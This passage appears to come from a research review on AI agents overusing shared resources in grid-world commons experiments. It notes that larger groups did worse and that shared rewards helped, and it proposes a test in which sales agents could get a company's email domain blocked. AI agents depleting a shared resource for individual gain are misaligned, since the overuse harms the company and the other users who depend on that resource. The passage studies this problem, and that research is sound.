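There is also some evidence that group size and reward sharing affect the outcome. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, larger groups did worse, and sharing rewards restored the harvest. Mao and Perrault's small language models, which trained on a team reward, kept some patches alive too. These results are not fully independent, because all of the worlds descend from the same design, in which a patch or tree that loses its last apple cannot recover. If the resource could recover from complete exhaustion, agents would have less reason for restraint, and a lapse would do less damage.

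There is much less evidence from outside grid worlds. The flooded job queue in Anthropic's experiment supports a prediction of congestion better than one of lasting depletion, because a queue can recover.

A closer test would use a shared resource that agents can damage in a lasting way. For example, several sales agents might send email from one company's domain. Each message could win a customer for the agent that sent it, but too many complaints could lead mail providers to block the domain for all of them. Experimenters could simulate the mail provider and vary the number of agents and whether each pursued its own sales or the company's total. If the grid-world finding carries over, larger groups with individual targets should get the domain blocked sooner, and a shared target should delay the block.
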